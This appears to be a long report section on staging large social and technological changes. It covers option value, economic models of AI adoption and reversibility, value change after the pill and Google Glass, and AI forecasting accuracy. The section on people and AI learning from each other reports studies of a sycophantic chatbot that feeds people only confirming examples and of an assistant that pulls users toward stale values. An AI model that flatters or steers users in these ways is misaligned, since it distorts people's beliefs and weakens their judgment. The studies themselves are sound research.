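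Other steps are irreversible from the first day. No one can recall a self-spreading organism after releasing it, or restore a valley's old villages after flooding them for a dam. A trial of such a step has to use a substitute, such as a sealed laboratory or a computer model, in which people can't live through the change itself.

The remaining difficulty is that it would take at least twenty years to learn how children raised under a new kind of schooling or family life turn out as adults. To be able to end the trial, a society would have to maintain the old schools, and teachers who knew how to run them, throughout that time. It could do this by leaving some towns as they were, which would also provide a comparison. But the trial's terms would have to stay the same through five or more elections, and families would keep moving between the two kinds of town.

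## When is it worth entering a stage in order to learn?

Keeping a town's old schools open for twenty years would be expensive, and much of the benefit would be knowledge. Economists have been working out since the 1970s when such knowledge is worth the money. They began with decisions about forests and valleys, and concluded that people should often wait before doing something they can't undo. But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and the effects of a new way of life may appear only once people are living it.

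### The value of waiting

Two papers made the case for waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower a project's expected benefit and justify restricting the project. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) gave the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

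Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide in ten years. Flooding now would bring a net gain of £10 million over those ten years. After that, the gain or loss depends on whether a plant that grows only in the valley has a medical use. If the plant has no medical use, the reservoir will be worth £60 million more than the valley. If it has one, the reservoir will be worth £40 million less. The two possibilities are equally likely, and botanists studying the plant will know the answer in ten years.

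An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the uncertain later effect with its average, a gain of £10 million. Flooding now is then worth £20 million and flooding later only £10 million, so the government floods now. But a government that waited would flood the valley only if the plant turned out to be useless. Waiting therefore gives it an even chance of £60 million, worth £30 million on average, which is better than flooding now. The analysis undervalued waiting by £20 million. This difference is the option value, or what it is worth to keep the choice open until more is known. (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea.)

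Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other analysts had used averages in this way. The correction doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk, since the government here cares only about the average result. Option value also can't be negative, because a government that learns something new can always follow its original plan.

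An irreversible step can be worth taking even when waiting has option value. If the reservoir's first ten years were worth £25 million, flooding now would be worth £35 million, while waiting would still be worth £30 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher making this point in reply to a critic who had confused option value with the whole case for preservation.

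Waiting also has option value only if people will learn something while they can still act on it. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If no botanist were studying the plant, the government would know as little in ten years as it does now, and waiting would be worth £10 million. If a contract already bound the government to flood the valley, the botanists' answer would make no difference.

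The conclusion is firmest for all-or-nothing choices such as this one. When people can choose the size of a project and its benefits don't rise in proportion to its size, expecting to learn more is not always a reason to start smaller.

### When only use reveals the harm

The botanists could study the plant without building a reservoir. Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning, and they thought it was the usual case for environmental damage. They contrasted it with oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. Having to act in order to learn strengthens the case for doing some of the activity. How much to do depends on how fast the evidence grows with the scale of the activity, and they stressed that this could be learned only from experience.

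The economist Joshua Gans applied the same distinction to AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before deployment. A pause helps only if people can learn about the harms during it.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods, which can stand for two stages. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period. If AI is harmful, full use also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*, so a planner who knew about the harm would stop using it. Partial use reduces both the benefit and any damage in proportion. The planner initially assigns a probability *m* to AI being harmful.

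If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out during the first stage equals the level of use as a share of full use. At 40 percent use, for example, the planner has a 40 percent chance of discovering the harm. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is harmless, but can't be certain unless use was complete.

Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 3, and the second stage counts nine-tenths as much as the first. A planner who ignored learning would adopt AI whenever 1 − 3*m* was positive, that is, whenever *m* was below 0.333.

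If the planner can go back, full use in the first stage reveals any harm, and the second stage goes ahead only if there is none. The two stages are together worth

(1 − 3*m*) + 0.9(1 − *m*).

This is positive until *m* reaches 0.487. When *m* is between 0.333 and 0.487, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first stage to learn what to do in the second. Partial use is never the best choice here, so the planner should either adopt fully or not start.

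If the planner can't go back, whatever share *x* adopts AI in the first stage must keep it in the second. The planner expands to full use if no harm appears. The plan is worth

(1 − 3*m*)*x* + 0.9[(1 − *m*) − 2*m*(1 − *x*) − 2*mx*²].

Inside the square brackets, the first term is the gain if AI is harmless. The second is the loss from expanding because the planner missed a harm, and the third is the loss from having found a harm but being stuck with it. More use in the first stage makes the second term smaller and the third larger. The best compromise is

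*x* = ½ + (1 − 3*m*)/(3.6*m*),

up to a maximum of full use. This gives full use until *m* reaches 0.208 and partial use from there to about 0.375. Beyond that, even the best partial plan loses money on average, so the planner should not start.

| Chance of harm (*m*) | First stage if people can go back | Worth | First stage if they can't | Worth | Value of being able to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
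| 0.10 | 100% | 1.510 | 100% | 1.330 | 0.180 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 1.120 | 100% | 0.760 | 0.360 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.730 | 59% | 0.280 | 0.450 |
| 0.35 | 100% | 0.535 | 46% | 0.088 | 0.447 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 0.145 | None | 0 | 0.145 |
| 0.55 | None | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's draft of January 2024. The draft also gives formulas that put the limit at 0.905 for a reversible stage and 0.424 for an irreversible one, but they don't follow from those payoffs. Correcting them doesn't change his overall conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. The published version, Gans (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

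The rows for 0.30 and 0.35 describe two planners who can't go back. The first is mildly optimistic and would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but the prospect of learning leads this planner to cut adoption in the first stage to 59 percent. The second is mildly pessimistic and would refuse AI if there were nothing to learn, but the same prospect leads this planner to try it at 46 percent.

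The ability to go back is worth most when the decision is close. The planner will probably never use it if harm is very unlikely, and shouldn't begin if harm is very likely. A government could use the last column as a rough budget for keeping an old system running during a trial. At *m* = 0.30, it could spend up to 45 percent of one stage's benefit on this and still do better than with an irreversible plan.

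### Finding the harm and reversing it in time

At *m* = 0.45, whether to enter the stage depends entirely on whether people can go back. Of 100 hypothetical societies in this position, 55 have harmless AI and gain 1 each in the first stage. The other 45 have harmful AI and lose 2 each, so the average result is a loss of 0.35. In the second stage, which is weighted by 0.9, the 45 stop and the 55 gain another 1 each. This adds 0.495 to the average, bringing it to a gain of 0.145. If none of the 45 could stop, the average would be a loss of 0.665.

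That small gain assumes that the first stage always reveals an existing harm. Suppose instead that it does so with some probability *r*. Societies that miss the harm go on to lose 2 again, and the plan is worth

0.145 − 0.81(1 − *r*).

This is positive only if *r*, the chance that the stage reveals an existing harm, is above about 82 percent. The threshold is lower for a more optimistic planner: 53 percent at *m* = 0.40 and 15 percent at *m* = 0.35.

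A failed reversal does as much damage as a missed harm, because society goes on using the harmful technology either way. At *m* = 0.45, the chance of both finding the harm and reversing the change before lock-in has to be above 82 percent. A planner with a 90 percent chance of finding the harm and a 90 percent chance of then reversing the change in time would succeed 81 percent of the time, just below that threshold. The four-year trial of asbestos work would have been far below the threshold, since its chance of revealing the disease was close to zero.

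Going back also costs money. At *m* = 0.45, the first stage is still worth entering if reversing it after it reveals any harm costs no more than about 0.36, or roughly a third of one stage's benefit. A school district that had to buy back its buildings and retrain its teachers could easily spend more than that.

### How small can the first stage be?

Gans's equation is based on the assumption that the chance of finding a harm is proportional to use, so a trial with a tenth of full use would find a harm only a tenth of the time. This makes small trials look useless, but the actual chance can be much higher or much lower.

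If a harm is so common that use by 10 percent of society would reveal it 90 percent of the time, a first stage of that size would be worth 0.306 at *m* = 0.45, even if no one who entered it could ever leave. That is more than twice the value of the full, reversible stage in the table. Only a tenth of society would be stuck, and the rest would probably learn whether the change is harmful.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style article, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This is sensible if a small experiment is more informative than his equation assumes. Small experiments wouldn't reveal effects that need everyone to take part, such as Stockholm's shorter queues.

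Research can sometimes replace use altogether, which Gans calls "lab learning". It can work for drugs and building materials because they behave in much the same way in a laboratory as they do after they go on sale. Gans is less hopeful about lab learning for AI that changes how people behave, since a laboratory may detect the direct effects but miss what happens once everyone has adjusted. For example, AI might make school assessment harder and demotivate pupils at first, but give them better personal teaching in the long run.

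At *m* = 0.45, a planner could stay out of the first stage, let researchers look for the harm, and adopt in the second stage if they found nothing. If the research cost nothing and revealed an existing harm more than about 57 percent of the time, waiting would be better than entering a reversible stage that always revealed it. The research could be much less reliable than the stage because no one would suffer the harm during the research.

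People can also reduce the damage itself. If retraining and income support cut *d* from 3 to 2, the planner at *m* = 0.45 would adopt AI even with nothing to learn. Gans points out that spending on such protection can therefore reduce the value of adopting quickly in order to learn.

He also recommends funding several designs of AI while one dominates the market, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant design turns out to be harmful. These alternatives need to be developed in advance, because one that exists only on paper does little to make a stage reversible. He cites nuclear power, whose designers chose a path for military reasons, though other designs might have been safer or more efficient.

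### When time reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make the opposite assumption about learning. They assume that evidence arrives as time passes, however few people use the technology. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

The model economy has many sectors, such as banking and schools, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If so, the harm comes to light at some unknown date, and each sector using the new technology begins to suffer damage. Sectors then try to switch back, but each has some probability η (eta) of being unable to. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools might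 be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the probability that one is coming. In their numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

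A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain is greater than

(chance of a disaster this year) × η × (cost of being stuck).

This sets a threshold for each year. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the threshold should adopt the new technology, and the others should wait. The threshold rises as the planner becomes more confident and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

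Suppose the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, future output is discounted at 4 percent a year, and η is one half. After 30 quiet years, the new technology produces about a fifth more than the old one. Taking the new technology's output as 1, a sector that adopts it gains about 0.165 this year. The chance that a disaster comes this year and leaves the sector stuck is about 0.13 percent. The sector should adopt if the damage would be twice its output, because the expected loss is then 0.150, but it should wait if the damage would be three times its output, because the expected loss is then 0.244.

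The only reason for caution in this model is the chance that a sector can't go back to the old technology. If there were no such chance (η = 0), every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In Gans's model, by contrast, a planner who can go back may still refuse to start, because the first stage can do harm while it lasts.

Faster progress might seem to be a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman compare growth of 2.6 percent a year in the new technology with 3.8 percent, where the damage from a disaster would be between one and five times a sector's output. Their formula gives these shares of the economy that should have adopted it if no disaster has come:

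| Years without a disaster | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth speeds up adoption slightly at first, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner, but then slows it a great deal. The damage from misuse is proportional to what the technology can do, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology suffers losses that grow just as fast. A loss that starts at 1 a year and continues forever has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. When growth is fast, waiting a few years also forgoes only a small part of the benefits, because most of them lie far in the future.

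This result depends heavily on the damage growing with the technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman kept the damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth called for faster adoption, and adoption was much quicker at both growth rates than when the damage grew. The main article finds that faster growth also favours adoption in sectors where the new technology's benefits would outweigh the damage even after a disaster. So before slowing a fast change, planners would need to know whether its harms grow with its power. The harm from AI fraud probably does, while the harm from closing a town's only school probably doesn't.

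The 40- and 60-year timetables are illustrations. They rest partly on a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something comparable was about 10 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled that figure to allow for lesser harms. Their model also doesn't work for a technology that grows faster than the discount rate, here 4 percent, because its future benefits would then add up to infinity.

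Acemoglu and Lensman found that companies left alone adopt a technology too early, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so it might adopt AI first in a sector where society should adopt it last. A uniform tax on using AI slows adoption in every sector but doesn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks lower. In a staged transformation, the early stages would cover the parts of life where a mistake would do the least damage, even if other parts had more to gain.

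### A cap that moves with the evidence

Most large social changes would reveal their harms through both wider use and the passage of time. More users help doctors notice a rare side effect, but a cancer that takes forty years to develop will take that long however many people are exposed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning and allows evidence from one to change how evidence from the other is interpreted. For example, a few odd symptoms in an early trial might look harmless until doctors see the same patients ten years later.

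In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date. It knows at least as much as the regulator. It also cares more about success than society does, or less about harm, but the regulator doesn't know by how much.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, and caps the company at that level. Below the cap, the company can do what it likes and pays no tax. Reassuring evidence lets the cap rise, and bad news can stop it from rising.

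Gans's numbers illustrate how such a cap would change. With a 30 percent chance of harm and no way to reverse adoption, the first cap would be 59 percent. If the first stage revealed no harm, the chance of harm would fall to about 15 percent and the cap would rise to 100 percent. If it revealed harm, the cap would stay at 59 percent because the people already using the technology couldn't stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved two theorems about this policy. The first is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might know and however its interests differ from society's. If the company knows nothing extra and always goes up to the cap, society gets what it would have got with the regulator in charge. If the company stays below the cap, it probably has private evidence of danger or expects to learn more soon. Since the company is less cautious than society,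 any reason it has to hold back is also a good reason for society.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its own policy. Several policies may give the same worst-case guarantee, but the regulator might want to abandon some of them after the technology has spread or the company has revealed what it wants. When the technology has a limited number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. For a staged transformation, this would mean planners could publish their rule for the size of the next stage before the first stage began, and later planners would still want to follow it.

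The guarantee is a minimum, so a regulator that knew more about the company might do better with another policy. The guarantee also depends on companies being less cautious than society. A company that held back for its own reasons, such as protecting an older product, would not give the public a useful signal.

A more serious limitation for a staged transformation is the assumption that scale never falls, which means people can go on or stay where they are but can't go back. The theorems are therefore about how fast to enter a change that people can't leave, and the right speed for a reversible one may be much higher. If a regulator applied the 59 percent cap to a reversible stage, the plan would be worth 0.469 instead of 0.730. Assuming that people can go back when they can't may be a worse mistake. At *m* = 0.45, the planner would expect to gain 0.145 but would lose 0.665 on average.

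Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, do include a way to reverse a stage. Their regulator first decides whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a "sandbox", a limited and supervised setting. After a test, the regulator either releases the system to the public or withdraws it. They find that a tax on harm can't do as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes. Sandbox testing is closer to a staged transformation, provided that a sandbox can reveal the harm.

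Koh and Sanguanmoo also mention that going slowly gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws or developing vaccines. If remedies are harder to apply at a large scale, society has a reason to keep the scale small for a while even when it already knows the danger.

### What the models leave out

Gans's planner doesn't know whether the harm exists, but knows how large it would be and would recognise it. Collingridge was worried about harms that no one had thought of, for which *m* and *d* would both be guesses. The guesses can matter a great deal, since raising the damage from 3 to 6 lowers the highest chance of harm at which a reversible stage is worth entering from 49 percent to 28 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values in their model.

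A rough guess is sometimes enough to decide whether to enter a stage, as Croy argued against Collingridge. If the chance of harm is 10 percent, a stage that would reveal any harm and that people could reverse would be worth entering even if the damage were 18 times the benefit. But a planner who doesn't know what to look for can't be confident that the stage would reveal the harm, and one who has misjudged how people will come to depend on the change may also be wrong about whether people can reverse the stage.

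The models also give the decision to an impartial planner. Acemoglu and Lensman, and Koh and Sanguanmoo, include companies with their own interests, but their regulators want what is best for society and read the evidence honestly. However, the chance of finding a harm can depend on who is looking, as it did with leaded petrol, and a planner who wants the next stage to go ahead may overestimate that chance.

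Even an honest planner adds up gains and losses across the whole population. A benefit of 1 and a damage of 3 may fall on different people, so a stage worth entering on average could repeatedly harm the same minority. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where the limits should be, and who should set them, to democratic debate.

Finally, people in these models value the same things after a stage as before it. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets*, a 1992 report, relaxes this assumption a little by considering the value of conserving nature when no one knows what people will want in future. It finds that this uncertainty is a strong reason for conservation. But a stage of social change might alter what people want. If a damage of 3 felt like 0.5 to people who had lived with it, they would vote to continue, and further evidence about the effects could not settle whether they were right.

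## Can people who have been changed by a stage still judge it?

If people can stop minding a harm by living with it, the Collingridge dilemma applies to values as well as effects. Before a technology arrives, no one knows which standards people will use to judge it, and by the time they know, the technology may have altered those standards. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) examines this version of the dilemma. Better forecasting wouldn't resolve it. Someone in 1908 who knew everything the car would do to towns would still have had to choose whether to judge those towns by the standards of 1908 or by those of people who grew up with cars.

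### Privacy and Google Glass

Kudina and Verbeek read online discussions of Google Glass to find out what people meant by privacy. Glass, which Google began selling to early testers in 2013, was a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. The dominant definition of privacy was control over information. According to *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022), Glass gave rise to other ideas of privacy alongside that one, to do with being in public, forming memories, communicating and building an identity. For example, a café customer might object to a stranger's glasses even if they recorded nothing, because the customer could no longer relax there.

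Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making". They argue that researchers can study values while a technology is reshaping them, and that this allows modest anticipation based on evidence. The planners of a stage could do the same from its first week and learn, well before the final vote, which standards people were starting to use. But few of the people discussing Google Glass can have worn it, and Google stopped selling it to the public in January 2015, so the discussions record first reactions, which may differ from what people would have thought after ten years with it.

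Camera glasses soon came back. A Prindle Institute commentary predicted that a later pair, Spectacles, would cause much less ethical concern than Google Glass had. It left open whether this would be for morally relevant reasons or because people had grown comfortable with being monitored. The same doubt applies to any stage that people like better at the end than at the beginning.

### The pill in the Netherlands

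Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, describes how technology can unsettle morality. People follow most moral rules out of routine. A new device may reveal consequences no one knew about, or let people break a rule without the usual penalty. People then start to argue about the rule and sometimes settle into a new routine.

His main example is the contraceptive pill. Before it reached the Netherlands, the prevailing morality allowed sex only within marriage and for having children, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. Over the following decades, sex before marriage became acceptable, couples planned their children, and marital rape became a crime. After these changes, most Dutch people who approved of the pill were judging it by a morality it had helped to spread.

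But the pill may have changed people's values less than this suggests. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) reports that individual values in the Netherlands had already begun to shift when the pill arrived around 1963, although the public norm had not. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which often failed, because they didn't want to contribute to abortions. The pill was reliable, so they could prescribe it with a clear conscience. By 1976, 40 percent of women were using it.

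Some people who approve of a change afterwards may therefore have privately approved of it all along and only later felt able to say so. Van de Poel draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm that few of them support because each believes the others support it. After a stage, people might likewise praise the new way of life because they think everyone else likes it. A secret ballot would help reveal this.

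The Netherlands also offers a comparison with people who took less part in the change. Marie and Zwiers, in *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access*, studied what happened after minors gained legal access to the pill in 1970. Access led women to delay marriage and children and to gain more education or skills. Minors in religiously conservative areas were less likely to benefit, and the effects disappeared where gatekeepers with moral objections, such as general practitioners, kept women from getting the pill. This comparison makes it much easier to separate the pill's effects from those of the 1970s in general. But it only shows what women did, not whether the new sexual morality was better than the old one. As van de Poel points out, someone can accept an explanation of why values changed and still either welcome or regret the change.

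### Learning or getting used to it

Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. On this view, new information or experience can justify a change of values, just as it can justify any other change of belief. For example, Swierstra remembers when offering a guest a cigarette was good manners, whereas now it might shock the guest. The norm changed because people learned that smoking was dangerous, and a host from 1960 who saw the evidence would probably accept the new norm.

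Nickel and colleagues imagine a different kind of change. One year there is no pill and people praise chastity. The next year the pill arrives, people get used to it much as someone from the countryside gets used to the city, and they praise reproductive autonomy. This can happen without anyone learning anything. The new values may still be better, but people's acceptance of them is poor evidence that they are.

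A vote at the end of a stage would look the same in both cases. Other evidence could help to distinguish them:

| Evidence | If people have learned something | If they have got used to the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of those living in the stage | They approve | They approve |
| Their objections from before the stage | The harm they feared did not happen | The harm happened, but they no longer mind |
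| Outsiders who see the results | Some come to approve | Few change their minds |
| People who have gone back and settled in | They still approve | They return to their first opinion |

The record of earlier objections has to include the reasons for them. Suppose a woman opposes a move to shared housing because she expects to lose her privacy, and approves of it two years later. If she has as much privacy as before, she has learned that her fear was mistaken, but if she has lost it and stopped caring, she has adjusted to the loss. Researchers need to ask for her reasons before the move, because people remember their old opinions badly, as the surveys in Stockholm showed.

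Nickel and colleagues found records of this kind for the pill. In the 1960s, students and staff at a Californian university debated whether its health service should supply birth control. Some British and American doctors disputed whether the pill was a medical treatment. Many black women in the United States distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of white control and coercion, but also wanted to decide for themselves when to have children. So at least some people reached their new views by weighing reasons, although those views could still be wrong.

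Outsiders can see the results of a stage without having adapted to it, but they may not understand what living through it is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change who they are. If outsiders still disapprove after seeing the evidence, it may be because they lack the experience. True outsiders may also be hard to find. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether a human baseline free of AI still exists, and a town that stayed out of a stage would probably use many of the same AI systems as the towns that joined.

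People who have gone back to their earlier way of life know both. If they still prefer the stage after settling into their old routines, it can't be because they prefer whatever they currently have. But those who leave by choice probably liked the stage least, so planners would have to choose some of the returners at random. A lasting change of taste could also be mistaken for learning. A former smoker may crave cigarettes for years without having discovered anything good about them. Philosophers describe such a person as having a desire they would prefer not to have. Researchers could therefore ask returners both whether they have a new taste and whether they are glad to have acquired it.

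### When people and an AI learn from each other

People would probably also discuss a stage with AI systems, which learn from what people tell them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this exchange can make a shared mistake permanent.

In the main example, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, which could be the effect of a stage on loneliness. In every round, each person makes a new measurement that is right on average but imprecise, then tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and shares the result, which each person adds to their own evidence. The people wrongly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their earlier reports. The AI also wrongly treats their reports as independent of its earlier answers.

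How much this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. With *N* − 1 people, confidence that passes from them to the AI and back is multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.09. The multiplier is 0.81, so after ten round trips only 12 percent of the original confidence remains, and new measurements can correct early errors. If both weights are 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and ten round trips multiply the original confidence by 38. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group reaches the truth if the multiplier is 1 or less, and becomes fixed on a false answer if it is more than 1. In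 all 15 simulations they ran with a multiplier of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

With 100 people, trust slightly above a tenth on each side is enough to cross the threshold. Whether a larger group would cross it depends on how the AI combines what people tell it. If the AI averaged the input of a million users, giving each a weight of one in a million, the multiplier would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and note that fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of its users would work against lock-in.

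They then simulated the exchange in ordinary language. A hundred agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, started with opinions from Reddit debates on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and drew only on the agents' own opinions. On every topic the agents lost most of their diversity of opinion and ended near one extreme. In one debate, they began divided, averaging near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and finished at about 0.9. No new facts justified this shift. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and a hundred copies of one model may agree more easily than a hundred people would.

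### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the diversity of those most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all subjects, it fell for both groups.

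Qiu and colleagues found more support at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If the new version had learned from recent users, diversity should have begun to fall faster then. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times, though on another measure it turned upwards once. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. On all six measures, new versions appeared to reduce diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure narrowly missed significance. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

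Another weakness of the measure is that it tracks which ideas people mention, not what they think of them. Two users who take opposite sides on abortion may mention the same concepts, so a fall in diversity could mean that people were raising fewer subjects but disagreeing as much as before.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, give another reason for caution. They found that a larger version of WildChat contains unusually many expert users and a good deal of automated use, some of which Qiu and colleagues had filtered out. They also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot over six months in 2024. The users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Newcomers could also explain part of the WildChat trends. However, Hicke and Tomlinson studied how people used AI, and people's values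 might change while their habits stay the same.

Other work supports parts of the mechanism. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that if a chatbot gives people only examples that fit what they already believe, each person becomes more certain, but the group gets no closer to the truth. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites evidence in the other direction. In one experiment it cites, on revising stories, groups of AI systems lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups.

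AI can also hold people to their old standards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a personal assistant that keeps a picture of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. When circumstances change steadily, anyone's values lag behind the ones that would suit them best. Without the influence of friends and chance, the model's equations imply that the assistant multiplies this lag by

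1 + (strength of the pull ÷ speed at which the picture updates).

With a pull of 0.2, if the assistant's picture of the user's values moves 5 percent of the way towards their current values at each step, the lag is five times as long as it would be without the assistant. If the picture moves 50 percent, the lag is 1.4 times as long. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both are out of date. In a staged transformation, an assistant that updates slowly could make people reject a stage by standards they would otherwise have outgrown. But the model assumes that one set of values suits the circumstances best, and people judging a new way of life may disagree about which set that is.

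Double counting is probably easier to reduce. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to recognise when a report only repeats earlier evidence. After eight repetitions, the models' beliefs had drifted about 90 percent less than those of models without this training. The researchers supplied the origin of every report, which people rarely know in everyday life. The organisers of a vote could take the simpler precaution of collecting people's opinions before showing them any AI summary of what others think.

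### How much is approval worth?

Suppose half of all stages are good. If living through a stage didn't affect people's standards, they might approve 80 of every 100 good stages and 20 of every 100 bad ones, so an approved stage would have an 80 percent chance of being good. If people get used to whatever they live with, they might approve 95 of the good stages and 70 of the bad ones, and an approved stage would have only a 58 percent chance of being good. But a rejected stage would have an 86 percent chance of being bad, because people would have rejected it despite getting used to it.

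People's rejection of a change can be much stronger evidence than their approval, provided they have had time to adapt. A vote against trams is weaker evidence if it takes place while the streets are still dug up. Approval is even weaker evidence if people have lost the ability to judge the change. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a plausible future in which people stay dependent on AI because it is hard to stop using it, even as its benefits shrink and they become worse at evaluating it.

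This calculation assumes that a stage is either good or bad, whatever people come to think of it. If the answer depends on their values, someone has to decide which values count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. Suppose a man rates his old life 7 and the new one 3 before a stage, but 5 and 8 afterwards. With equal weights, the old life scores 6 and the new one 5.5. If his later ratings count double, the new life scores about 6.3 and the old one 5.7. The ratings can't determine the weights, so a society would have to choose the weights itself, preferably before it knew which result they would produce.

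The date of the vote matters too. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, though other studies have found that adults' values change after migration or a financial crisis. If Inglehart is largely right, most people voting two years into a stage would still hold their old values but have little evidence about its long-term effects. After twenty years there would be far more evidence, but many voters would have grown up inside the stage. Their parents' objections would still be useful, but only if someone had recorded them at the start.

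## Does AI make a stage easier to foresee or to undo?

If AI systems could forecast how a stage would turn out, no one would have to wait twenty years for evidence about it. If they also made the stage easier to undo, both halves of the dilemma would be less severe. AI has made progress on both, but mostly in forecasting answers to questions that someone has already thought to ask, and in undoing changes to systems that few outsiders depend on yet.

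### Forecasting events and experiments

Researchers grade forecasts of world events with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in 2023 GPT-4 could not significantly beat always answering 50 percent in a live tournament. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, the best models by 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see a human crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records, scored 0.096.

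These differences are smaller than they sound. A forecaster who gave a 65 percent chance to everything that happened and 35 percent to everything that didn't would score about 0.122, and one who gave 69 and 31 percent would score 0.096. The models have also improved since. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, put the best model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081 on a revised scale. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. If the trend held, the best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters.

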